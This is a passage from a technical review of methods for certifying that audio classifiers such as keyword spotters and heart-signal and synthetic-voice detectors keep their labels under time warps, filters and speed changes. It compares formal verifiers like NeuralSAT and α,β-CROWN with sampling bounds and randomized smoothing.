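Across both tasks, NeuralSAT proved 947 of 1,944 problems and found no counterexamples. The preprint's tables list the other 997 as timeouts, but its definition of an unsolved problem also includes runs that ran out of memory or hit a software error. Some of the 997 may well have failed in these ways, given 48 million neurons on a card with 24 GB of memory.

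The developers attribute the lower keyword results to the longer recordings, which more than double the number of neurons. Differences between the signals may also contribute. If a heart signal varies less from one sample to the next than speech does, shifting it by the same number of samples changes its values less and makes them easier to bound.

Robustness to linear warps was the easiest to prove for both tasks. The developers say this is because linear warps changed the signal less than the others did. If so, the comparison reflects the size of the warps more than their shape, and it does not show that robustness to a uniform speed change is easier to prove than robustness to an uneven warp of the same size. The meaning of "Gaussian" is also unclear. The offsets might follow a smooth bell curve, which would speed up one part of the word and slow down another, or they might be drawn at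 random for each sample, which would add jitter that hardly resembles a change in speaking rate.

### What a timeout leaves open

A timeout leaves a problem undecided, so the true share of keyword problems in which the label stays constant is between 78 and 100 percent for the weakest warps and between 5 and 100 percent for the strongest. The steep fall in the number of proofs therefore does not show that the classifiers fail more often under stronger warps.

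A tester could probably prove more by splitting the range from 0 to 0.3 into three ranges of width 0.1 and running each as a separate query with its own 60 seconds. Within each query, the reading positions would vary by no more than in the weakest test, so the first bounds on the warped samples might be about as tight as in that test. This would fail for recordings on which the correct label's lead shrinks as the warp gets stronger. The time limit is only a convention, so a tester could also raise it. Ten minutes for each of the 700 unsettled keyword problems would take less than five days on the same machine.

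The developers interpret the lack of counterexamples as a sign that the warps preserve the signals' structure. The evidence for this is weak, because a proved problem cannot have a counterexample, which leaves only the 997 unsettled problems, and the preprint does not report how many values of z the verifier tried on them. The same tools found counterexamples for filters, so their search works to some extent, but each trial of a warp on a keyword spotter involved more than a thousand times as many neurons as a trial of a filter.

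The preprint does not describe a direct search, which would take much less computation. Ordinary software can compute the warped clip without the warp network and pass it to the classifier. As with a grid of speeds, trying 1,000 values of z would reveal any failure that covers more than a thousandth of the range. If the search found no failures, loose bounds would be a much more likely explanation for the unsettled problems than hidden errors.

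Even if a classifier made no errors on warped clips, that would not show that the signals are intact. A classifier can give a clip the same label after warping has made it unintelligible to every listener, and it will almost certainly give the same label if the warp is tiny. A listening test is needed to determine whether a warped "stop" still sounds like "stop".

### Filters and echoes

Filter problems were far easier. NeuralSAT settled 1,051 of 1,080 keyword problems involving low-pass filters, high-pass filters and echoes, even with a time limit of only 30 seconds and z as high as 1.

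| Range of z | Keywords: proved | Keywords: counterexample | Keywords: timeout | Heart: proved | Heart: counterexample | Heart: timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 360 | 0 | 0 | 248 | 5 | 35 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 349 | 1 | 10 | 153 | 79 | 56 |
| 0 to 1 | 296 | 45 | 19 | 77 | 174 | 37 |

These figures are much more informative about the classifiers than the warp results are, because so few problems timed out. When z can go up to 1, the label changes in at least 45 and at most 64 of the 360 keyword problems, and in at least 174 of the 288 heart-signal problems. According to the preprint's text, there were no keyword counterexamples up to z = 0.5, but its table contains one.

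The developers suggest that speech withstands filtering because the filters preserve the features that identify a word, while they substantially alter a heart signal. This is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in their labels and training data. We cannot tell from the warp results whether the keyword spotters are also more robust to changes in timing. The heart classifiers have more proofs under warping, but that may be only because their networks are smaller.

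*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, which the developers presented at a software engineering conference in July 2026, summarises these results in its abstract by stating that VeriS "successfully verifies 78%" of the specifications. That is 4,289 of 5,508 problems, which also include image classifiers under motion blur, and it counts 760 counterexamples as successes. This is reasonable for measuring how often a tool reaches an answer, but VeriS proved robustness in 64% of all the problems and in 35% of those that involve keyword spotters under time warps.

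### What made the proofs possible

The developers repeated the warp tests without their simplifications of the warp network to measure how much these helped. Without them, the verifier solved none of the 1,944 problems. With them, it solved 521 of 648 problems at the weakest setting, 283 of 648 at the middle one and 143 of 648 at the strongest.

This test removed two simplifications at once. One merges multiplications and additions into a single layer, and the other replaces absolute values with ReLUs. Merging saves some computation but doesn't tighten linear bounds, because multiplications by constants and additions introduce no slack. Replacing absolute values with ReLUs therefore probably accounts for most of the difference. Testing each simplification separately would show whether it does.

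The choice of verifier mattered too. The table gives the percentage of problems that each one solved for keywords and heart signals together.

| Verifier | Low-pass | Echo | High-pass | Linear warp | Sinusoidal warp | Gaussian warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 93 | 89 | 92 | 61 | 38 | 45 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting z | 95 | 90 | 95 | 47 | 25 | 29 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 39 | 20 | 34 | 41 | 23 | 27 |

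For filters, splitting the range of z works much better than splitting neurons, as one would expect with a single input, but for warps it works only slightly better. Perhaps each calculation with 48 million neurons takes so long that α,β-CROWN can make only a few splits of either kind within a minute. If so, a smaller warp network that leaves out the pairs of samples whose weight is always zero might restore the advantage.

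NeuralSAT, which chooses its splitting strategy automatically, did best on warps. It comes from the same group as VeriS, whose first author, Hai Duong, has published several papers on NeuralSAT. The group may have known better how to make a network easy to verify with NeuralSAT than with α,β-CROWN, so the gap between the two tools may not hold in general.

The developers also compared VeriS, for filters only, with an older approach that puts a box around the possible inputs. Their version of it lets every weight of the filter vary independently between the same limits and calculates the lowest and highest value each sample could take. With these boxes, the verifier proved none of the 3,564 filter problems, even at z up to 0.1. It returned 3,546 supposed counterexamples, but these were points in a box that also contains many inputs the filter could never produce.

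This comparison favours VeriS somewhat. For a single filter, each sample moves in a straight line from its original value to its filtered value, so the smallest possible box is easy to calculate. The comparison uses larger boxes, and the developers acknowledge that these may not be the smallest possible. The smallest boxes might have allowed some proofs at low strengths, but for warps even those would probably be too large.

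### Why z cannot yet be read as a speed

For a uniform speed change with offsets c[i] = m·i, the speed factor is α = 1 + m·z, so m is the change in the speed factor at full warp. The preprint calls one group of warps linear, which suggests offsets of this form, but it gives neither the value of m nor its sign, so readers cannot tell whether the proofs cover faster or slower playback. The program's public code may contain the values.

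The table shows what the results for linear warps would mean for three possible sizes, assuming that the clips are played faster.

| Offset at the end of the clip, full warp | α covered at z up to 0.1 | α covered at z up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 samples | 1 to 1.00005 | 1 to 1.00015 |
| 200 samples | 1 to 1.005 | 1 to 1.015 |
| 4,000 samples | 1 to 1.1 | 1 to 1.3 |

In the first case, the 112 proofs at the weakest setting would cover no more than the clock drift of an ordinary sound card. In the last case, they would cover the faster half of the range from 0.9 to 1.1, which would be an impressive result. The preprint's small sinusoidal example uses offsets of up to two samples, but it has only four samples, so it is a poor guide to the size of the warps in the tests.

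The pattern of timeouts is weak evidence about the size of the offsets. As long as no offset exceeds one sample, every warped sample is an exact linear function of z, so the warped clip follows a straight line, just as a filtered clip does. The verifiers settled nearly all the keyword problems with filters, so the sharp rise in timeouts at z = 0.3 suggests that offsets exceeded one sample by then, although the size of the warp network may also be responsible. But one sample in 4,000 is a speed change of only 0.025 percent, so this evidence rules out very little.

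For sinusoidal and Gaussian warps, the largest offset alone does not determine the local speeds. A sinusoidal warp with offsets of up to 40 samples changes the local speed by at most about 6 percent if it completes one cycle over the clip, but by up to 63 percent if it completes ten. A useful description of the tests would therefore state both the largest offset and the range of local speeds for each warp at each value of z.

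### From the tested networks to deployed ones

M3 and M5 differ from many keyword spotters in practical use. They have about 39,000 and 52,000 weights, including the filter layer, which is large enough to be realistic for a battery-powered device. Their other differences from deployed systems therefore probably matter more for verification than their size.

The VeriS tests include no classifiers that first calculate a log-mel spectrogram or that use recurrent or attention layers. All three make tight bounds harder to obtain, and many deployed keyword spotters use at least one of the first two. Attention layers, which weight each part of a recording by its relevance to the others, loosen the bounds by multiplying uncertain quantities together.

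A deployed spotter also usually listens continuously and classifies overlapping windows of sound, so the same spoken word appears at different positions in successive windows. A proof for one clip covers only one position and doesn't rule out a mistake in the next window. One wrong window may not matter, though, if the device combines the scores of several windows or responds only when several agree. A proof for such a system would need to cover its response to the whole stream, for example by showing that it reacts to "stop" exactly once at every speed in the range.

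ExactLine could in principle settle the problems on which the verifiers timed out, because convolutions, ReLUs and the usual forms of pooling are all piecewise linear.

### Proofs for combined changes and other time series

Recordings that play too fast usually also contain noise, and a proof about the warp alone does not cover the combination. Duong and colleagues tested the equivalent for images, combining a blur or another filter with independent noise on each pixel. For horizontal motion blur alone, α,β-CROWN proved 169 of 300 problems and found counterexamples for 73. When each pixel could also change by up to 0.04 and the weights along the blur could vary separately, it proved 50 and found counterexamples for 206.

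Part of this increase comes from the freer blur, which alone raised the number of counterexamples to 120, and the rest comes from adding noise. The networks and images differ too much from keyword spotters for the numbers to apply there, but the tests are a good reason to check a warp and faint noise in the same query. This is straightforward to set up, since the noise can be added as extra inputs after the warp layer. However, the verifier then has more than one input, and with noise on all 4,000 samples, splitting the range of z would not be enough to remove the slack.

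Duong and colleagues also measured the effect of letting more of a filter's weights vary freely. In one set of 300 problems, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 87 when a fifth of the weights were free and on 168 when all of them were. These filters have at most 81 weights. A family of time warps that gives each of 50 short segments its own speed would need a similar number of variables, and each would act through the much larger warp network. Proofs that cover all such warps at once therefore seem a long way off with this method.

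Verification of classifiers for other time series has also had to leave out part of the system. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani et al., 2025) examines a program that detects faults in the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. The program estimates friction from a series of measurements, counts how often the friction jumps by various amounts, and passes the resulting histograms to two neural networks. Each network has one hidden layer of ten neurons, small enough for the verifier Marabou to settle every query.

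However, the proofs cover only the two networks. Longuet and colleagues could not include the earlier processing, which was not designed for verification. They considered random noise, a gradual trend, missing data and a change in amplitude, but no changes of timing. A moderate time warp would leave the histogram almost unchanged if the program still found every jump, because the histogram records how large the jumps are and not when they occur. But the program finds the jumps by fitting a line within a moving window of fixed length. If the measurements ran faster, more jumps would fall within one window, and the program might miss some of them. A proof about the networks alone would not reveal this, just as a proof about a keyword spotter's log-mel input would not reveal an error in how the device computes that input.

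## What can be guaranteed by sampling speeds instead of proving all of them?

Running a complete device on recordings at random speeds tests every part of it, including the resampler and the log-mel calculation, and does not require access to the network's weights. Such sampling can support two guarantees. One limits the probability of an error at a speed drawn from a stated distribution. The other covers every speed in a range, but only for a modified classifier that votes over many speed-changed copies of each recording.

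### Counting errors at random speeds

Suppose a classifier mislabels a clip at a fraction q of the speeds between α = 0.9 and 1.1. If a tester draws 1,000 speeds uniformly and independently from this range, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − q)^1000, which is about one in a thousand when q = 0.0069. A tester who sees no errors can therefore state with 99.9 percent confidence that q is below about 0.7 percent. With one error in 1,000, this limit rises to about 0.9 percent.

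If n random draws produce no errors and the accepted risk of a false statement is r, the upper limit on the error probability is roughly ln(1/r)/n. Making the limit ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, but the number of runs grows only logarithmically as the risk falls. This helps when a tester checks many recordings. With a risk of one in a thousand for each of 300 recordings, the chance of at least one false limit could be as high as 30 percent. Reducing the risk to one in a million per recording lowers this to at most 0.03 percent and only doubles the number of runs.

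A limit of 0.7 percent still allows failing speeds with a total width of 0.0014. A grid of 1,000 evenly spaced speeds would be better at finding a single failing interval, because it would hit any interval wider than 0.0002. But if the failures consist of many tiny intervals, a grid can miss them all even when they fill most of the range, whereas random speeds are extremely unlikely to miss them all.

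Counting errors on random samples also works for time warps with many parameters. If the classifier makes no errors on 1,000 random warps of a clip, each setting separate speeds for 50 segments, the same 0.7 percent limit on the failure rate applies. However, most random warps speed up some segments and slow down others, so the shifts largely cancel out. A low failure rate on such warps is therefore little evidence that the classifier can withstand the rare pattern an attacker would look for.

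### Using the scores as well as the labels

Counting treats a narrow win for the correct label the same as a clear one. PV-VASM, the method that Kushnir and colleagues published in March 2026 for detectors of synthetic voices, also uses the scores. Let Z be the probability that the detector assigns to "genuine" for a genuine recording at a random tempo. The detector makes an error when Z is below 1/2. For any positive number s, Chernoff's inequality gives

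probability of an error ≤ average of e^(s(1/2 − Z)).

The expression on the right is above 1 for every error and positive for every correct answer, so its average cannot be lower than the share of errors. When s is large, confident correct answers add almost nothing to that average. With s = 50, the highest value that PV-VASM allows, the expression is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for a score of 0.99.

Nobody knows the true average over all tempos, so PV-VASM estimates it from samples:

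1. It draws k batches of n random tempos and records the detector's scores.
2. It calculates the average of the expression for each batch.
3. It takes the largest of these averages and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin.
4. It calculates a limit on the probability that the result is still below the true average, which is (1/(1 + 0.01·n/c²))^k.

The number c is the coefficient of variation of e^(−sZ), which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. With 40 batches of 500, the limit in step 4 is low enough for Kushnir and colleagues' purposes if c is below about 3.4. But c is also unknown, so PV-VASM estimates an upper limit for it from the same samples.

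The method builds on *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021), a paper on images that assumes c is close to 1. CC-Cert also works for more than two labels. If a keyword spotter gives "stop" a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1, the label cannot change unless some probability moves by at least half the gap, or 0.35. CC-Cert bounds the chance of such a move. The bound is cautious because probabilities can move further than this without changing the label.

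### Results for tempo changes

Kushnir and colleagues tested PV-VASM on 300 recordings that the detector classified correctly at their original tempo. They drew α uniformly from 0.75 to 1.35, and a quarter of that interval lies outside the range used in training. The table shows the number of recordings for which PV-VASM bounded the probability of an error below each threshold. The intended risk of a false bound was one in a million for each recording.

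| Samples per recording | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 batches of 500 | 242 | 244 | 249 | 264 |
| 20 batches of 1,000 | 243 | 247 | 252 | 267 |

The published table has two more columns, which are easy to confuse. One gives the bound on the detector's error probability, which averages about 4 percent. The other gives the limit from step 4, which concerns errors by PV-VASM, not by the detector, and averages 0.0064 for batches of 500 and 0.0077 for batches of 1,000. Kushnir and colleagues themselves cite the low values in this second column as evidence that the detector is robust.

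At the loosest threshold, 36 recordings have no guarantee with batches of 500. The detector may have failed on them at many tempos, or c may have been too large for a reliable bound. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that these two explanations are hard to tell apart. Reporting how many of the 20,000 samples the detector misclassified would help distinguish them.

The detector was much less robust to changes of pitch. For shifts of up to six semitones at the original tempo, only 176 recordings were below the strictest threshold and 187 below the loosest. A true speed change over the range tested for tempo would shift the pitch almost as far, so the good tempo results probably do not apply to speed changes.

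### Does the bound improve on counting?

At a threshold of 0.001, PV-VASM gives no stronger guarantee than counting errors. A single error in a batch of 500 adds at least 0.002 to that batch's average, and even in a batch of 1,000 it pushes the final bound above 0.001. Every recording with a bound below this threshold must therefore have passed all 20,000 samples without an error. For these recordings, counting alone limits the error probability to 0.0007 with the same confidence and without an estimate of c. Counting could also cover recordings that PV-VASM leaves out because they have one or two errors or many samples classified correctly by a narrow margin.

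For a limit of 0.00001, counting would need about 1.4 million samples, while PV-VASM reports this limit after 20,000. This reduction depends on the estimate of c. Suppose the detector gives a genuine recording a score of 0.99 at almost every tempo but only 0.1 at one tempo in 10,000. A set of 20,000 samples has about a 13.5 percent chance of missing every bad tempo. If it does, all the observed scores are equal and the estimated c is zero, although the true value is about 100 at s = 50. PV-VASM would then report an error probability far below 0.00001 when the true one is 0.0001. This would happen about once in seven attempts instead of once in a million.

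A detector would behave this way only if its score could drop sharply and recover within a very narrow range of tempos. That may be rare, but it is possible because time-stretching software can make abrupt jumps, and samples alone cannot rule it out.

PV-VASM also chooses s after seeing the samples, but the inequality in step 4 applies to an s chosen beforehand. The printed formula for the upper limit on c appears to be missing a "−1" from the standard approximation. With 20,000 samples, the printed formula never gives a limit above about 1.03, even when the estimate is higher. The software must use something else, because the published averages require a limit of at least 6 for some recordings. Even the standard approximation assumes that the data follow a bell curve, which e^(−sZ) generally does not.

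Pautov and colleagues also compared their method with counting and concluded that it gives smaller bounds on the probability of failure from fewer samples, because it uses the distribution of the scores. They used 6,000 copies per image and reported thresholds as low as one in ten billion. At their stated confidence, counting would give a bound of about 0.35 percent if all 6,000 copies were classified correctly. In one test with scaled and brightened photographs, 10.4 percent of the images met the strictest threshold, but only 10.2 percent kept the correct label on a grid of fixed changes. If both figures refer to the same images and the same range of changes, at least one image that met the threshold failed on the grid. This would be very unlikely if its failure probability were below one in ten billion, so the bound was probably too low.

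### From random speeds to every speed

The counting limit allows the classifier to fail at some speeds. Randomized smoothing removes this exception by replacing the classifier with a new one, which runs the original classifier on each clip at many random speeds and returns the most common label.

This protects against every speed in a range because changing a clip's speed only shifts the range of log-speeds (logarithms of α) that the classifier samples. Playing a clip at α₁ and then playing the result at α₂ gives a total speed of α₁·α₂, so the logarithms add. If the classifier draws log-speeds uniformly from −0.2 to 0.2, and someone has already changed the clip's log-speed by 0.08, the total log-speeds run from −0.12 to 0.28. The new range overlaps four fifths of the old one, so at most a fifth of the votes can change. If "stop" originally had 99 percent of the votes, it still has at least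 79 percent.

The usual version draws the log-speeds from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a guarantee for any change whose parameters add up in this way. For speed, the argument runs as follows. Suppose "stop" wins a share p of the votes on the original clip. A speed-up by γ on the log scale moves the whole bell curve up by γ. The vote for "stop" falls most if the old classifier outputs "stop" at all speeds up to some threshold and never above it. For the share to be p, this threshold has to be σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. After the shift, "stop" still has at least

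Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − γ/σ)

of the votes. This is more than half as long as γ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p), and the same limit applies to slowing down.

With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233, which covers every speed from α ≈ 0.79 to 1.26. "Stop" is guaranteed at least about 91 percent of the votes at α = 1.1 and about 63 percent at α = 1.22.

The table shows what it takes to cover the whole range from 0.9 to 1.1.

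| σ | Required share of votes | Speeds of the middle 95% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.2% | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 85.4% | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 0.2 | 70.1% | 0.68 to 1.48 |

With a wider curve, a smaller majority is enough, but the old classifier has to handle more extreme speeds. A wider curve also makes it harder to distinguish labels that differ in speed or pitch, such as a high and a low warning tone.

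The true share p is unknown, but counting gives a lower limit for it. If 688 random copies all get the label "stop", p is at least 0.99 with 99.9 percent confidence. The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, and the original classifier could still fail on the same clip at α = 1.03. A device therefore has to run the vote on every clip, and with a finite number of copies it sometimes has to abstain because the vote is too close.

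### When speed changes do not add up

The addition rule holds for an ideal, endless recording, but on a fixed-length clip the order of the changes matters. If someone slows a one-second clip to α = 0.9, the software cuts off the last tenth of the original. When the voting classifier speeds the clip up again, it puts silence where the final "p" of "stop" used to be. If the speed-up comes first, the clip keeps its ending but loses the frequencies above 7,200 Hz. Interpolation also changes the samples at each speed change.

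Fischer and colleagues encountered the same problem with rotated images, which require interpolation between pixels. When they applied the formula without accounting for the interpolation error, they found violations of the guarantee for 14 of 30 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They still found violations for ten photographs after darkening the corners, which rotation can push out of the frame. They found none when they replaced each pair of rotations with a single rotation by the combined angle, which confirms that the repeated processing caused the violations.

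They correct for the error with a second layer of smoothing:

1. They estimate an upper limit E for the difference between two successive changes and the equivalent single change.
2. They make the inner classifier robust to any added noise up to size E by having it vote over copies with random noise.
3. They smooth this inner classifier over the parameter of the change, such as the angle.

The two layers multiply the number of runs. For images of handwritten digits, Fischer and colleagues used 200 rotations with 10,000 noisy copies each, or two million runs per image, which took about 22 seconds. The result was correct and certified for rotations up to 30 degrees on 85 percent of the digits. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the share was at most 16 percent. In one version of the method, they also estimate E from the received image alone by calculating which originals could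 have produced it.

Blurring the images and darkening their edges reduced E considerably. On CIFAR-10, the largest observed error was 18.17 with neither measure and 0.51 with both. For speed changes, the equivalents would be a low-pass filter and silence at both ends of the clip. A device that keeps more sound than the clip contains could also change the speed before cutting the clip, so that the copies it makes would not lose the end of the word.

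Fischer and colleagues' audio experiment tested changes of volume, for which the rule is simple because gains in decibels add up. On 100 spoken commands, the base classifier was right 93 times. The smoothed one was correct and certified for 92, 89, 83 and 69 percent at changes of up to 1, 2, 3 and 4 dB. (The paper mislabels the corresponding amplitude factors, 1.12 to 1.58, as decibels.) They estimated E only for changes of up to 3 dB, so the 4 dB figure is doubtful, and they expected their limit on the error to hold for only about three quarters of recordings. Some amplified recordings exceeded the largest value that 16 bits can store, which destroyed information, as cropping does, and made the error much larger.

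*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) handles changes that involve interpolation by applying the change at many fixed parameter values, calculating how much the result can vary between neighbouring values, and making the classifier robust to noise of that size. It certified 30.4 percent of ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 30 degrees. It also handles scaling, which resembles a speed change.

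None of these smoothing studies certifies a speed or tempo change. Tempo changes would be harder to certify than speed changes, because two successive stretches leave different artefacts from a single stretch. Stretching the spectrogram's frames leaves no such artefacts, and two of these stretches would be nearly equivalent to a single combined one. *GSmooth* (2022) describes Fischer and colleagues' method and TSS as limited to simple transformations whose mathematics is easy to analyse.

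### What an audio certificate covers

A certificate also depends on where in the processing the random change takes place. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) smoothed two classifiers with random noise at different points, one trained to recognise spoken commands (Speech Commands) and the other environmental sounds (ESC-50). The table shows the share of recordings that were correctly classified with some certified tolerance.

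| Where the noise was added | Standard deviation | Speech Commands | ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 0.02 | 92.1% | 65.5% |
| Log-mel spectrogram | 0.02 | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Waveform | 0.0025 | 92.3% | 68.7% |
| Waveform, then clipped to ±1 | 0.0025 | 80.1% | 53.7% |

The guarantees for log-mel noise and waveform noise are not comparable, although log-mel noise seems to give the better result on environmental sounds. A change of 0.02 in a log-mel spectrogram changes a band's energy by about 2 percent, whereas in a waveform it changes the value of a sample by 0.02.

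Clipping the audio after adding noise creates a different classifier, and the guarantee applies to that classifier. Park and colleagues report that clipping multiplied the effective size of the noise by more than 200. Their figures imply that the recordings had an average level of about 1. Clipping at ±1 must therefore have cut off many peaks of the clean sound, so the increase mostly reflects damage to the recording.

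The same certified radius can also represent different noise levels relative to the signal. At the lowest noise setting, both datasets had a median certified radius of 0.007996. This is the highest value possible with 10,000 copies, so at least half of the clips in each dataset reached it. The radius was 84 dB below the signal for Speech Commands and 91 dB below it for ESC-50. Both datasets had the same average level, so the difference comes entirely from clip length, which was one second for Speech Commands and five seconds for ESC-50.

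None of these certificates covers a noticeable speed change. At the highest noise setting, the median radius for speech was about 1/2,000 of the size of the signal. For a one-second tone at 1,000 Hz, a speed change stays within this radius only if α differs from 1 by less than about 0.00000014. Covering the speeds from 0.9 to 1.1 with the grid method of Li and colleagues would therefore require testing roughly 700,000 speeds for this tone. With 10,000 noisy copies at each speed, the classifier would have to run about seven billion times.

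Smoothing directly over speed avoids this enormous grid, but the second layer of smoothing would have to account for the remaining processing error. Linear interpolation alone alters a 440 Hz tone by several times the 1/2,000 in Park and colleagues' tests. A developer would need a much better resampler or a classifier that tolerates more noise.

A speed certificate should also state whether the software normalises the volume before or after padding, because the two versions need separate certificates. A clip played at α = 1.1 and then padded to its original length is about 9 percent silence. Normalising the average level after padding makes the speech about 0.4 dB louder, which does not happen if the software normalises first.

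Other work on certified robustness for audio has also concentrated on noise. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Korzh and colleagues, which certifies speaker recognition against additive perturbations, and earlier work that adapted smoothing to speech recognition.

### Cost and strength compared with exact proof

| | Counting | Smoothing over speed | Exact proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier covered | The original | The voting version | The original |
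| Speeds covered | All but a small share | Every speed in the range, if the processing error is bounded | Every speed in the range |
| Certainty | Stated confidence | Stated confidence | Certain, apart from rounding |
| Access to weights | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Work for one clip | 1,000 runs for a limit of 0.7% | About 700 runs for α from 0.79 to 1.26, plus the work for the processing error | A verifier run, which may end without an answer |

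Sampling works with far larger networks than formal verification does. Kushnir and colleagues' detector uses wav2vec2, whose 95-million-weight version is about 2,000 times as large as the keyword spotters in the VeriS proofs about time warps. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network, although each run takes longer on a larger one. But a verifier's bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

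For accidental speed changes, counting errors at sampled speeds is usually enough, but a filter that people try to evade needs a guarantee for the whole range of speeds. Randomized smoothing could provide one for a large model on a server. On a battery-powered keyword spotter, it would probably use too much energy because it runs the model hundreds of times for every decision, while an exact proof adds no computation once the device is in use.

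A tester can also use sampling when a verifier can't settle a problem. Testing 20,000 random warp strengths on each of the 700 keyword problems that NeuralSAT left unsettled would take 14 million runs, or less than half an hour at 10,000 clips per second. For each problem, the tester would either find an error or conclude, with a one-in-a-million risk of being wrong, that fewer than 0.07 percent of the strengths cause one.
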